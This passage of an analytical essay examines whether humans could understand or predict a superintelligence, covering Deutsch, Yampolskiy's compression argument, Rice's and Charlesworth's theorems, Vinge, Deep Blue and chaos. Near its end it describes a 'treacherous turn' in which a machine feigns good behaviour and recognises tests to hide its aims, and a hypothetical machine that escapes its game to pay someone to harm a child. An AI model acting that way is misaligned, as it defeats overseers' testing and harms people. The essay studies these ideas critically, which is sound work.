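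Deutsch says that nobody could prove from an AGI's starting state what it will never think, short of running it, and he doesn't claim that we could predict such a thinker. He told Patel that we could even understand laws of physics that contained a function nobody can compute. He said physicists would write it as f(x) and study its properties, and would still understand the laws even though they couldn't make some predictions.

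Deutsch also thinks that anyone who calls something impossible should explain why. "It may be beyond us" could apply to any subject, so it explains nothing. Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?*, a review of his book *The Beginning of Infinity*, reports that he likens Rees's suggestion to a belief in magic. The reviewer considers Rees the more scientific of the two and challenges Deutsch with an example from his own field. Deutsch finds quantum mechanics perfectly clear because he accepts the many-worlds interpretation, in which a particle takes every path open to it, in different universes. The reviewer says that very few other physicists find this compelling, and asks whether something that convinces almost nobody is really an explanation. It could be, since good explanations often start with few supporters. But if physicists can't agree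 on whether they understand their best theory, it will be hard to tell whether humans have understood a superintelligence's theories.

### Running a program without understanding it

Suppose a superintelligence writes down its reasoning as a program, and a woman carries out every step by hand. She gets the right answer, but she may have no idea what the reasoning was about. The philosopher John Searle made this point in 1980 with a story about a man in a room who follows a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside think a Chinese speaker wrote his replies, but he doesn't know any Chinese. Some philosophers answer that the man and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if they are right, the man still can't explain what he wrote.

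Universality guarantees only that a person could do what this woman does, given enough time and paper, not that she could explain why the reasoning works.

Deutsch accepts that universal hardware is not enough. He told Patel that an ape's brain could probably run a human mind if someone could make the necessary changes neuron by neuron. That does not mean apes can understand quantum mechanics. The same issue came up in a forum debate, which a user called DragonGod started by defending a view close to Deutsch's. A critic pointed out that an ant is also a universal computer, and someone replied that universal *learning* depends on the software rather than the neurons.

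That reply seems right, but the argument then depends on its software half, and Turing proved nothing about that half. The claim that there is only one way to create explanations comes from Popper's theory of knowledge. Even if every thinker guesses and criticizes, some may make much better guesses than others. If an ape could claim that no thinking exists beyond its own, we would want a better reason to believe it than the ape's failure to imagine any.

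Deutsch's remedy for missing equipment, which is to add it to the brain, also changes his claim. If someone can understand a theory only after adding a device to her brain, that shows what augmented humans can understand. Deutsch doesn't see a sharp line here, because people have used technology to help them think since they invented writing. But a new module for mathematical insight would change the brain itself in a way that a notebook doesn't. If any amount of rebuilding is allowed, "humans can understand it" means that something that began as a human could understand it.

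### Can everyone understand everything?

If all healthy people are universal explainers, they should all be able to understand quantum computing. Patel found this hard to believe. He cited a survey that put 21% to 24% of Americans at its lowest literacy level, where people can't find the expiry date on a driving licence or add up a bank deposit slip.

Deutsch answered that a problem affecting so many people must lie in software. His friend Brett Hall would like to speak Mandarin but will never want it enough to do the work. Some of Deutsch's relatives had to move to a very foreign country and quickly learned languages they had never expected to speak. Someone who doesn't think in terms of logic would need to learn much more than a language to understand quantum computing, but Deutsch believes she could.

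Patel then brought up studies of identical twins raised in different families. He said the twins' IQ scores have a correlation of 0.8, about the same as for one person's scores on different days. Deutsch suggested that twins might share some unnoticed trait that affects how parents treat them, but he couldn't say what the trait was, so this is a weak reply. A slow computer is still universal, so Deutsch's principle could survive even if Patel is right that much of the difference between people is in the hardware. But the principle would be much less reassuring, because fairly small differences between brains would be enough to keep some people from understanding a subject in one lifetime.

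In the debate that DragonGod started, someone asked at what IQ a person becomes a universal learner. Anyone who answers 90 has to explain why nobody at 80 qualifies and why ten points above the line only save time. If there is no line, universality comes in degrees, and some other mind might have more of it than the cleverest human. Computers have a sharp threshold, because a machine that can't repeat steps or store results isn't universal however fast it runs. People might have one too, but nobody has located it.

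### A trillion steps

Suppose the shortest explanation of some decision has a trillion steps, and a reader takes in one step per second without ever stopping. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so she would need about 32,000 years to finish. If she shared the work with other readers, it would take almost 3,500 careers of 80,000 hours each, and no reader would follow more than a tiny part of the explanation.

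Deutsch's answer is to give her more speed and memory. If she thought a million times faster, she would finish in less than twelve days. He argues that once somebody builds a computer that thinks faster than a brain, we can use the same technology to make our own thinking just as fast. Patel doubted that anyone could expand a brain's speed and memory so easily, and the doubt seems reasonable. An artificial mind could move to faster chips as soon as they were available, but those chips would not speed up a person's neurons. She would need implants, or a way to run her own mind on a computer, and nobody can provide either. Deutsch may be right that both are possible, but they would not help people who had to deal with a superintelligence before either existed.

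Speed also does not help equally with every problem. If each extra city doubled the work of finding the shortest route, a mind that ran a million times faster could handle only about 20 more cities in the same time, because 2^20 is just over a million. Such growth would limit a superintelligence as well.

A calculation with a trillion steps can have a much shorter explanation. Adding up every whole number from 1 to a trillion takes nearly a trillion additions. But you can pair 1 with a trillion, 2 with a trillion minus 1, and so on, and each pair adds up to a trillion and one. There are half a trillion pairs, so the answer is 500,000,000,000,500,000,000,000. A schoolchild can follow this in a minute, and then work out the answer for a list that stops at a billion. The 32,000 years are therefore a problem only when there is no such shortcut, and Yampolskiy tries to prove that this will sometimes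 happen.

### Yampolskiy's argument from compression

Yampolskiy proposes two impossibility results. The first is that some decisions are unexplainable, by which he means that no explanation of them is both comprehensible and 100% accurate. The second, "incomprehensibility", is that for some decisions no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation. He presents these as complementary because the first is about giving an explanation and the second is about receiving one. But if "comprehensible" means that some human could completely understand the explanation, they are the same claim, because the first then also means that no human could completely understand any 100% accurate explanation.

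He makes the claim only about some of a superintelligence's decisions, and accepts that we can fully explain a program that plays noughts and crosses. He argues that a decision depends entirely on the machine's model and its input data, and that a useful explanation must be simpler than the whole model but keep all the information relevant to the decision. Explaining is therefore a kind of lossless compression, which means shortening a file so that someone can recover the original exactly. Any combination of model and data can be written as a number, and mathematicians have proved that no method can shorten every number. He concludes that some decisions have no explanation simpler than the model itself.

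A computer stores a number as a string of bits, each 0 or 1. There are eight strings of three bits. Only seven strings are shorter: four with two bits, two with one bit, and the empty string. Each shorter string can stand for only one of the eight, because otherwise nobody could tell which original to recover. So at least one of the eight has no shorter version.

Large savings are rarer still. There are 2^20, or 1,048,576, strings of 20 bits. To save ten bits or more, a method has to replace a string with one of at most ten bits, and there are only 2^11 − 1, or 2,047, of those, so it can shorten fewer than 1 string in 512 by that much. The same limit holds for longer strings, because at most 2^(n−9) − 1 of the 2^n strings of n bits can become ten or more bits shorter. For a saving of 100 bits or more, the proportion is below 1 in 2^99.

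Yet people compress files every day, usually by far more than ten bits. This works because the files contain patterns. English text repeats common words, and neighbouring parts of a photograph tend to have similar colours. The counting argument covers all possible strings, most of which look like coin tosses. A capable agent's decisions aren't a random sample from that set. To do well in new situations, an agent has to exploit patterns in the world, and patterns make compression possible.

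A trained network's weights may look fairly random, since they started out as random numbers, but an explanation doesn't have to reproduce randomness that makes no difference. Engineers often round weights from 16 bits to 4, which discards three quarters of the bits, with little effect on what a network can do. An explanation might lose nothing of interest by leaving out that detail, even though a compression program would need it to recover the original file.

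Yampolskiy also confuses explaining a model with explaining one of its decisions when he demands 100% accuracy. Suppose the mortgage network in his example rejects every applicant whose monthly repayment would exceed their income, regardless of other facts. "Your repayment would exceed your income" is a completely accurate explanation of such a rejection. It omits almost everything about the network, but nothing that could have changed the decision. He says an explanation should keep only the *relevant* information, but then treats the entire model and its data as relevant.

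Even where no compression is possible, length in bits is a poor measure of difficulty. A random ten-digit telephone number can't be compressed by much, but it is easy to understand. Yampolskiy himself quotes earlier work by José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague, who distinguished the amount of information in a string from how hard it is to understand. He also argues that a human could never fully understand some minds because they have many more possible states than a human mind does. This would be true if understanding something required a separate thought for each of its states. But a machine that adds two ten-digit numbers can receive 10^20 different pairs of inputs, and people understand addition after thinking about hardly any of them.

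If the compression argument worked, it would also apply to human decisions. Yampolskiy accepts this, and points out that people can't say how they recognize faces. But then being unexplainable in his sense doesn't distinguish a superintelligence from a person, and we often understand people well enough.

I think a more modest version of his argument works. Some decisions may depend on a vast number of small considerations, with no pattern that would let anyone leave most of them out. If a billion facts each push a decision slightly one way or the other, and the total barely favors one option, no short account can explain exactly why. The counting argument can't show how common such decisions are.

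### Rice's theorem

Other limits concern what anyone can find out about programs in general. Turing proved in 1936 that no program can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program will eventually stop. This question is called the halting problem. Suppose somebody did write such a program, called Checker. She could then write another, called Contrary, that runs Checker on Contrary's own text. Contrary loops forever if Checker prints "stops" and stops at once if Checker prints "never stops", so Checker is wrong about Contrary either way.

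The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result in the early 1950s. He proved that if some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no program can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has that property. Behaviour here means the outputs a program gives for its inputs. One such property is returning 7 when given 3. To find out whether some program P stops, we could write a new program that runs P, throws away the result, and then returns 7 whatever its own input was. The new program has the property exactly when P stops. So a program that could always detect the property could also solve the halting problem, which Turing showed no program can do.

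The theorem concerns a program's behaviour, not its text, so we can still check whether a program has more than a hundred lines. It assumes that programs can use unlimited memory, and it requires the checking method to give a correct answer for every program. Symons and Horner (2019), in *Why there is no general solution to the problem of software verification*, observe that software engineers had long informally assumed that no method could verify all software.

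A method that fails on some programs may still work on the ones people care about. In *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, Charlesworth (2014) mentions a team coordinated by Microsoft Research whose software proves that certain practical operating-system programs stop. Another team's software proves that certain programs, including one that controls access to memory, never stop. Neither result conflicts with Rice's theorem. Designers can also choose to write programs that are easy to check.

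Hard cases don't have to be contrived, though. Charlesworth describes a program of fewer than two dozen lines that searches for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem, which says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is greater than 2. The program stops only if it finds one. Any programmer can understand how it works in a few minutes, but mathematicians needed more than 350 years to prove that it never stops. Someone can therefore understand a program's workings completely without being able to predict its result. Rice's theorem limits prediction and verification, but has little bearing on whether a person could understand a given explanation. The theorem would also limit a superintelligence, at least if the superintelligence were a program.

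In *On Controllability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2020) defends studying the worst case because it shows what resources a complete solution would need, and he compares this with computational complexity and cryptography. Cryptography is a doubtful example, because a cipher is secure only if nearly all messages are hard to crack. Similarly, every checker fails on some program, but that doesn't show that it fails on a typical one, or that we would fail to understand a typical idea of a superintelligence's. Yampolskiy also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who noticed that people use "impossible" both for what someone has proved impossible from stated assumptions and for what they can't see any way to do. Rice's theorem shows impossibility only in the first sense, and only for a method that must cover every program.

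### Charlesworth's theorem

Arthur Charlesworth's comprehensibility theorem, first published in 2006, deals more directly with whether one mind can master another. Charlesworth illustrates it with a game in which two players, A and S, receive the same program and try to determine whether it halts. A player can win by answering correctly when the other answers incorrectly, or by proving her own answer and proving that the other player will never give the correct one. According to the theorem, if A can correctly deduce certain facts about S's correctness, A can also correctly deduce that S lacks A's ability to solve halting problems.

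A can be any agent, human or artificial, since Charlesworth models an agent as a function from whole numbers to whole numbers. S must be a program whose every answer is an attempt to settle the halting problem it was given. A's proofs about S must be valid in a formal system that includes ordinary arithmetic and proves no false arithmetical statements. A doesn't have to be right about anything else, so the theorem avoids the usual assumption that people reason infallibly.

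However, it requires A to know a great deal about S. For *every* program, A must be able to prove whether S gives a wrong answer about it, and to prove what S's answer is whenever the formal system permits a proof. A must also be able to draw a few simple logical consequences from these facts.

The proof uses a version of Contrary built from S. If S answers the question about Contrary, its answer is wrong, for the same reason as before. If S never answers, Contrary waits forever and so never stops. A can prove which of these happens, so it gives the opposite of S's answer if there is one, and otherwise answers that Contrary never stops. Either way A is right and S is not, so A beats S on this program.

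Suppose S can correctly settle every halting problem that humans can. Then humans can't prove that they beat S at any problem of this kind, so by the theorem they can't meet all those demands for S. This applies whether S is superintelligent or only matches us, and it also applies to a superintelligence that tries to master its own program.

This is a real limit, but someone can fail Charlesworth's conditions and still know a great deal. For example, someone who could prove exactly how S would behave on every program except Contrary would fail them. His 2006 paper used the word "understand" to state the theorem, and in 2014 he removed it for clarity. That was a good decision, because the theorem is about what an agent can prove.

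Charlesworth (2019), in *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition*, proves a related result without assuming that the agent's answers are correct. If a program can accurately simulate the agent's answers, that program can be used to construct a halting problem that the agent can't answer correctly. He concludes that no person or finite group of people could fully comprehend their own thinking. This conclusion also relies on computer scientist Donald Knuth's claim that people don't really understand something until they can teach it to a computer.

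Knuth's standard is useful in programming, but it gives an odd result here. Suppose someone asks you, "Is your next answer going to be 'no'?", and you may only say yes or no. You can't answer correctly, yet anybody listening can see that either answer will be wrong. You fail because the question is about your own answer, not because it involves a deep truth that is too difficult for you. Charlesworth's halting problem is much more complicated, but the agent fails to solve it for a similar reason, and a different agent might solve it easily.

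One can use the same kind of construction to prove a limit on machines. *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-Level Reasoning* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once. A system is accurate if it never makes a false claim, though it may decline to answer. It is trusted if people assume that it is accurate, and human-level if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

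Their proof uses a program, P, that takes another program, Q, and a record of the system's reasoning about Q. If the record is genuine and ends with the conclusion that Q always stops, P runs Q and returns a different output from Q's. Otherwise, P stops immediately. If the system is accurate, P must always stop, because it only runs programs that always stop. But the system can't conclude this about P. If it did, someone could give P its own text and the record of that conclusion, and P would have to return an output different from its own. People who trust the system can therefore prove that P always stops, which the system has to leave unanswered.

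This doesn't make those people cleverer than the system. They get their answer by assuming that the system is accurate, and the system could presumably work out that the same answer follows if it is accurate. Panigrahy and Sharan also say that looser definitions of their three terms may avoid the conflict. But their result does show that being unable to answer a question designed around oneself is not a good measure of intelligence, for people or machines.

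### When possible in principle is not enough

The two camps agree on more than one would expect. Yampolskiy allows that humans may belong to the same class of computer as a superintelligence "theoretically, given infinite time". But he argues that an unaugmented human, who can hold about seven items in mind, will never catch up in practice with a machine that can hold a trillion. He compares this gap to the one between simple machines and more powerful ones. For example, a machine that can count only to seven can check that brackets match only when they nest up to seven deep, while a machine with unlimited memory can check them at any depth. However, people and real computers are both finite, so the difference between them is how far each gets before running out of memory.

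Deutsch also separates what someone can compute in principle from what she has the time and memory to compute. He believes that a universal computer can simulate any physical process, but he told Patel that no computer would have enough memory or time to simulate the whole universe. Similarly, he thinks our ancestors were universal explainers for hundreds of thousands of years but created almost no explanations, because their cultures suppressed new ideas.

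Even for a tiny computer, a method that works in principle can be useless in practice. Rice's theorem assumes unlimited memory, so it does not cover real computers. A computer with 300 bits of memory and no outside input has 2^300 possible states, so within that many steps it must either stop or return to an earlier state. Anyone could find out which by watching it for long enough. But 2^300 is about 2 × 10^90, and the observable universe has only about 10^80 atoms, so waiting is not a usable method. Somebody would have to find a shortcut by understanding the particular program.

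One participant in the debate DragonGod started thought it didn't matter in practice whether an AI could have a thought that no human could understand in a billion years. Another gave the example of a medieval lord facing someone who makes gunpowder. The lord is the same kind of thinker as the gunpowder maker and could learn the chemistry, but he doesn't know what is going on and may not have time to find out. DragonGod still doubted that an AI could solve problems humans could never solve, but came to think that it might solve in a reasonable time problems that would take human scientists centuries.

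An idea whose shortest explanation takes 3,500 careers to read would be consistent with both Deutsch's and Yampolskiy's views, because humans could understand it with enough time and memory, but no human alive ever would.

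## What can be known about an agent whose actions cannot be predicted?

A medieval lord can't predict what a gunpowder maker will do next, but he may correctly guess that his castle is in danger. People who try to forecast a superintelligence are in a similar position, and they disagree about how much they can know. Some have called events after its arrival unknowable. Others think we can often predict what a cleverer agent will achieve, even when we can't predict how.

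### Vinge's wall across the future

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, ran into this problem when he tried to write about minds greater than his own. *Vingean uncertainty*, an entry in the online reference work Arbital, quotes his account of how the editor John Campbell rejected one attempt with a letter that began, "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else."

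Vinge later predicted, in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), that technology would produce greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, and said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He called the event a singularity, a point at which we have to discard our models of the world because they stop working. He wrote that science fiction writers who extrapolated carefully already "felt an opaque wall across the future".

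Vernor Vinge, like Bostrom after him, didn't think superhuman intelligence was only a matter of speed. He asked whether a dog's mind, run at very high speed, would gain any human insight from a thousand years of living as a dog.

Yet in the same paper Vinge made a confident prediction about a superhuman mind. He imagined a prisoner who thinks a million times faster than his jailers, so that he experiences a year in about 32 seconds of their time. Vinge had "little doubt" that the prisoner would eventually give them helpful advice that happened to set him free. He could predict that the advice would work without knowing what it would be, which he couldn't have done if the wall were really opaque.

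*A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* describes a 1998 debate on Vinge's idea, organized by the economist Robin Hanson. Thirteen people commented, and the most common objection was to Vinge's claim of unknowability. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) quotes two of the critics. The physicist Michael Nielsen thought it "ridiculous" to claim that we can't make useful predictions, and suggested starting with what the laws of physics exclude. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to spread through space in a growing sphere, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.

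Hanson objected that a creature with human-level cognition could understand higher levels at least in a general way, though perhaps slowly. Vinge admitted that he had no "killer argument" against this. He still leaned towards the strong claim, but said that a more level-headed view had become more plausible to him. For example, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a person, but processes outside its awareness might give it extraordinarily good intuition. We can imagine such a mind fairly easily, because most of what happens in our own heads is also unconscious.

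Vinge ended up defending the claim that superhuman intelligence would bring forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable" than those of the past. Hanson, in *Singularity* (1998), found it hard to object much to this and accepted that Vinge didn't literally mean "unknowable". This is a large retreat from "unknowable", since we can still partly understand something that is less understandable. When another correspondent wrote that a posthuman whose actions he could predict would be no different from a wind-up toy, Hanson replied that there is "a vast region of predictability" between a toy and the incomprehensible.

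In the email discussion, Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) explored that region. Hal Finney took up the common comparison between humans facing a superintelligence and insects facing humans. An insect has no idea what a human is thinking, but its instincts contain a simple model of the world, and humans are in it. Butterflies avoid large animals, including people with nets. Lice and cockroaches have lived very successfully alongside us. So even if we were like ants to a superintelligence, we might predict the few things about it that mattered to us. The comparison is less comforting than Finney made it sound, because selection fitted those instincts to dangers that insects had met many times. A cockroach can run from a foot, but nothing in its instincts warns it about a new poison. (Another participant, Mitchell Porter, announced that he had settled the main questions by flipping a coin.)

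### Why nobody could predict all of Deep Blue's moves

The usual argument that we can't predict a cleverer agent concerns Deep Blue, which beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. With its steps written out, the argument in Arbital is:

1. Suppose you could work out exactly which move Deep Blue would make in any position.
2. Then in any game of your own, you could work out what Deep Blue would play in your place, and play that.
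3. So you would play at least as well as Deep Blue.
4. But you don't play that well.
5. So you can't predict all of Deep Blue's moves.

Deep Blue's programmers were weaker chess players than Deep Blue, so they could not know all its moves in advance. Yampolskiy presents the same reasoning as a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict a superintelligence's decisions.

The argument is valid, but it only rules out predicting *every* move. A decent club player could predict many of Deep Blue's moves, such as obvious recaptures. If she had a 95% chance of predicting each move in a 40-move game, she would have about a 13% chance of predicting all 40 correctly. Her few mistakes would probably come in positions where Deep Blue would play better than she would, so they could easily lose her the game.

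The argument also applies only to what people can do with the resources they have. Someone with an exact working copy of Deep Blue could run it to predict Deep Blue's moves, and could also use it to play equally well. An agent can be unpredictable without being cleverer than us. For example, a program that searches among options people rarely consider can surprise them and still be worse than they are at the task.

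### More certain of the result than of the moves

Deep Blue's programmers knew that it would try to win, and by 1997 they had good reason to think it would often succeed. Someone can be unsure of every step an agent will take and still be fairly sure of where the steps will lead. Arbital explains how this is possible with an imaginary opponent called RandomBlue.

Suppose you play chess against Deep Blue and, before each of its moves, write down how likely you think each legal move is. If you have no idea which it will choose, you can give each of 20 legal moves a probability of 5%. A second opponent, RandomBlue, picks its moves at random using your probabilities. You would assign the same probabilities to either opponent's next move, but you should expect to lose to Deep Blue and beat RandomBlue.

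Suppose, as a simplified case, that you know one of three moves wins and the other two lose, but not which one wins. You give each move a probability of 1/3. Deep Blue can calculate which move wins, so it plays that move. RandomBlue finds it only one time in three. If ten such positions came up in a row, RandomBlue would choose the winning move every time in only one game out of 3^10, or 59,049. You are equally unsure about both opponents' moves, but their results differ because Deep Blue's choice depends on a fact about the position that you don't know, and RandomBlue's doesn't. A mind with unlimited computing power could work out that fact from the rules of chess, so it wouldn't share your uncertainty about Deep Blue's move.

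You should also react differently to a surprising move from each program. When Deep Blue makes a move you thought unlikely, it has rated that move above the one you expected, so you have probably overlooked something and your prospects are worse than you thought. If RandomBlue made the same move, you should be pleased, because a randomly chosen move is probably bad.

This kind of confidence depends on knowing the agent's goal and knowing that the agent is good at achieving it. The goal also has to be within reach. Deep Blue might well have lost if it had started without its queen. When we don't know an agent's goal, we can look at what its past actions led to. If many puzzling actions led to one easily described result, that result may be the goal. But several goals can fit the same record. A chess program that lets a website's customers win half their games might be aiming at close games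 or at subscriptions, and its owner might not find out which until those goals required different moves.

### A sketch of an air conditioner

An agent is "cognitively uncontainable" when we can't think of all the strategies it might use, or can't tell which one it will choose. Deep Blue was mildly uncontainable because its opponent could see every legal move but couldn't tell which was best. In Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, Yudkowsky calls an agent *strongly* uncontainable when it can use facts we don't know to make plans that we wouldn't recognize as good even if we saw them in advance.

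His example is an eleventh-century person who wants to cool a house. That person would understand a plan to bring cool water from the river and run it over surfaces near the house. But suppose someone shows them a sketch of an air conditioner without explaining it or switching one on.

An air conditioner compresses a gas, which makes it hotter than the air outdoors. The gas flows through a coil outside, where it loses heat and turns into a liquid. The liquid passes through a narrow opening into a second coil at lower pressure, where it evaporates and becomes colder than the room. A fan blows the room's air over this coil, and the gas returns to the compressor.

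To see why this works, he would need to know how pressure affects temperature and that electricity can drive a motor. Without those facts, he would see a closed loop of pipe that nothing cold enters. If he guessed that it would warm the house, he would be partly right, because the machine gives out more heat than it removes. An air conditioner that uses 1 kilowatt of electricity to take 3 kilowatts of heat from a room releases 4 kilowatts outside.

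A longer version on the forum LessWrong moves the observer back to the tenth century. According to that version, he lacks knowledge rather than cleverness, since he belongs to the same species as the engineer. He could probably learn the missing facts in a few lessons. The example therefore shows that people can fail to recognize a good plan, but it isn't evidence that some plans are beyond human understanding. The LessWrong version treats that as a separate question and compares it to a chimpanzee encountering an air conditioner. The medieval observer could also check that the machine works by switching it on and feeling the cold air, but strong uncontainability is most serious when nobody can safely try a plan first.

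One argument for expecting a superintelligence to act in ways we cannot predict is historical. People in the tenth century had no idea how much physics they were missing, and we have no guarantee that ours is the first generation to know the real laws. The argument is weaker for subjects whose laws have been tested very thoroughly, such as chemistry. But chess players know all the rules of their game and can still be baffled by a good move. If we knew all the laws, we would know which results are impossible, but there would still be a great many possible plans that we had never thought of.

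### Why noughts and crosses is different

A child who knows the best strategy for noughts and crosses can force a draw against any opponent, even a superintelligence. She can't always predict a perfect opponent's next move, because several moves may be equally good, but none of them can beat her. People have been able to find the best strategy because the game is small. Two players can fill the nine squares in at most 9 × 8 × 7 × … × 1, or 362,880, orders, and many of those are equivalent by symmetry.

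Chess has too many possible games for anyone to check them all. With 30 legal moves at each of 80 turns, there would be about 10^118 games, so a player who searches better can gain a large advantage. Business and war are even harder to search exhaustively, because nobody has a list of the legal moves. The same is true of human psychology, where people have often discovered surprising ways to influence one another.

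The proof that the child can't lose at noughts and crosses covers only what happens on the board, but the child's opponent, a machine, is also part of the physical world. Arbital describes a hypothetical machine that switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch the child.

### What a superior agent still can't do

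Nielsen's suggestion of starting with physics works quite well. LessWrong gives the example that no agent, however clever, should be able to turn lead into gold using ordinary chemical reagents, since chemical reactions don't change one element into another. People can also discover new limits in theories they already have. In 1982 physicists proved from the basic rules of quantum mechanics, known since the 1920s, that no device can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Applying this theorem to real devices assumes that quantum mechanics correctly describes the world, which is a judgement, though one with excellent evidence behind it.

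A weaker argument against faster-than-light travel is that it would make it harder to explain why no alien civilization seems to have reached us. But there might be no such civilizations, and LessWrong itself calls this sort of evidence weak.

Chaos limits prediction in a different way. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) describes chaotic systems as those in which uncertainty grows exponentially. Suppose the error in a weather forecast doubles every day. Instruments a thousand times more accurate would extend the useful forecast by only about ten days, because 2^10 is roughly a thousand, and a millionfold improvement would extend it by about twenty. More generally, if errors multiply by about 2.72 in a time τ, a forecast that starts with error ε stays within a tolerance T for τ × ln(T/ε). No agent can reduce ε to zero, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle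 guarantees some uncertainty at the scale of atoms.

Weather forecasts become useless after about ten days, when the historical average for the date is more accurate. So we can at least predict that a superintelligence won't be able to tell us in January whether a particular afternoon in June will be wet, unless it can control the weather.

AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) compares three games. People already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so no machine can do better. In chess, people were far from perfect, and machines now play much better than they do. In pinball, neither a person nor a machine can plan a shot in which the ball bounces more than a few times before it comes back, because its path is chaotic. A machine could still beat a person by reacting faster, or by keeping the ball away from the most chaotic parts of the table.

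The theorem about chaos applies to detailed, long-range prediction of demonstrably chaotic systems. It doesn't exclude statistical predictions, which are often possible, and AI Impacts relies on judgement when it extends the argument to people. Individual neurons and small networks of them can behave chaotically or non-chaotically. When they are chaotic, errors typically grow by a factor of 2.72 in less than a second, but nobody has established how much of this chaos affects a person's behaviour. Heninger and Johnson think it likely that some important aspects of human behaviour are inherently unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence might find it harder to manipulate people, because it couldn't simulate someone and test sentences on the simulation until one worked.

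Chaos is a serious obstacle to a plan that has to run for months without correction, but a much smaller one to an agent that can keep watching and intervening. AI Impacts uses chaos to dismiss stories in which a confined machine makes a remark that slightly changes someone's tone of voice and so sets off a long chain of events that ends in disaster. AI Impacts is right that no agent could foresee such a chain, but most manipulation doesn't require that much foresight. A persuasive person says something, watches how the listener reacts and chooses the next remark accordingly. AI Impacts also notes that people can partly control the weather, by seeding clouds for example, if they keep adjusting what they do.

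The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman think that extra intelligence helps less with long-term goals than with short-term ones. They conclude that people aided by narrow AI could compete with a superintelligence. AI Impacts finds this unlikely, because people are bad at many things that aren't inherently unpredictable, and a low limit on one skill doesn't show that people are close to the limit on others. Intelligence also still gives some advantage in chaotic situations.

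Some predictions depend on what almost any agent would find useful. Arbital gives the example of discovering an enormous, well-designed alien machine. We don't know what the machine is for, but we can infer that its superconducting cables carry electricity efficiently. Energy is useful for so many purposes that we can be more confident about this part of the design than about the aliens' final goal. Writers on AI similarly expect agents with very different goals to seek energy, materials and their own survival, a pattern they call "instrumental convergence".

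Yampolskiy goes further and calls these subgoals universal, but there must be exceptions. An agent whose only goal was to switch itself off would have no use for a power station. It is reasonable to expect these subgoals in agents with large, open-ended goals, but that expectation rests on a judgement about which goals agents are likely to have.

### Danaher's comparison with sceptical theism

In *Why AI Doomsayers are Like Sceptical Theists and Why it Matters* (2015), the philosopher John Danaher argues that some people who worry about AI face a problem familiar from the philosophy of religion. Atheists often argue that some suffering has no justification that we can see, and so probably has none. Sceptical theists reply that a being who knows everything could have reasons beyond our understanding, so our failure to see a reason isn't evidence that there is none. Their critics respond that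 if God's reasons are beyond us, we also can't infer anything from his apparent kindness or rule out that he has some unknown good reason to deceive us.

Danaher sees a similar argument in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. Bostrom warned of a "treacherous turn", in which a machine behaves well while it is weak, to win trust, and turns on people once it is strong enough. We could then infer little from good behaviour in tests about what the machine will do later. Danaher argues that this could either reduce the doomsayers' position to absurdity or give us another reason to accept it. If we may be unable to understand the machine's reasons, we can't trust either its apparent friendliness or our predictions of harm.

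The best reply is that the reasons for a treacherous turn are easy to understand. A prisoner who plans to reoffend has an obvious motive to behave well before his parole hearing. Sceptical theists appeal to purposes that we can't grasp, whereas Bostrom's argument needs only an agent whose purpose conflicts with ours and who is clever enough to hide it. We may not be able to imagine how the agent would act against us, just as we can't predict how Deep Blue will win, but the prediction that it would try rests on reasons we can understand.

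This reply shows that we should still expect to be harmed if a very capable agent wants something that requires harming us, but not how likely such an agent is. The comparison with chess can mislead, because in chess one player's win is always the other's loss. Elsewhere, an agent might get what it wants without harming people, and if it can find strategies that we can't imagine, some of those may be harmless too. Anyone who relies on unknown strategies to argue for disaster has to explain why the harmful ones are more likely.

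Good behaviour can also be better evidence than the idea of a treacherous turn implies. Suppose we start with odds of 1 to 9 that a system is only pretending to share its makers' aims. If a pretender and an honest system would both pass every test, a pass leaves the odds unchanged. But if a pretender would fail one test in five at random, and an honest system would never fail, twenty straight passes bring the odds down to about 1 to 780. A pretender that could recognize tests wouldn't fail them at random, so these passes are much weaker evidence about a superintelligence than about a system that can't tell when it is being tested.

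We also have a way of learning about a machine's purposes that theologians lack, because people will build the machine, or at least build whatever builds it. Bostrom suggested in 1998 that we could predict much about the future by asking what values the creators of the first superintelligence would hold. He assumed that they wouldn't make a serious mistake in passing those values on. Deep Blue's programmers could be sure that it was trying to win because they had written the instructions to search for winning positions. The designers of a trained neural network write its training objective, but not the goals, if any, that it ends up with.

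## How can designers build a capability they do not understand?

Designers can build a capability they don't understand, even though computers only follow instructions that people write, because an objective is often much easier to write down than the abilities that would score well on it. An engineer who doesn't know how to build a circuit that tells two sounds apart can still check whether a circuit does so. If a computer runs that check on thousands of circuits and keeps the best ones, she may get a working circuit that she can't explain.

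### Lovelace's engine and Turing's pupil

Ada Lovelace stated the objection in 1843, in her notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She wrote that the engine could not originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform" (notes reproduced on the website Classics in the History of Psychology).

Lovelace thought it was enough to know the series of operations, even if nobody had carried them out and the answers were unknown. Her example was a set of about 295 numbers that describe irregularities in the Moon's motion. The astronomers who had calculated them disagreed about the sign of 14 and agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the engine to remove the arithmetical mistakes. She accepted that people might fail to predict a machine's results, but assumed they would understand its method.

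In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) replied to Ada Lovelace that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been hasty in working out what to expect. He thought that people who deny machines can surprise us assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately sees all its consequences. He had written a small program for the Manchester computer that took one sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from its outputs to predict the result for an untried number.

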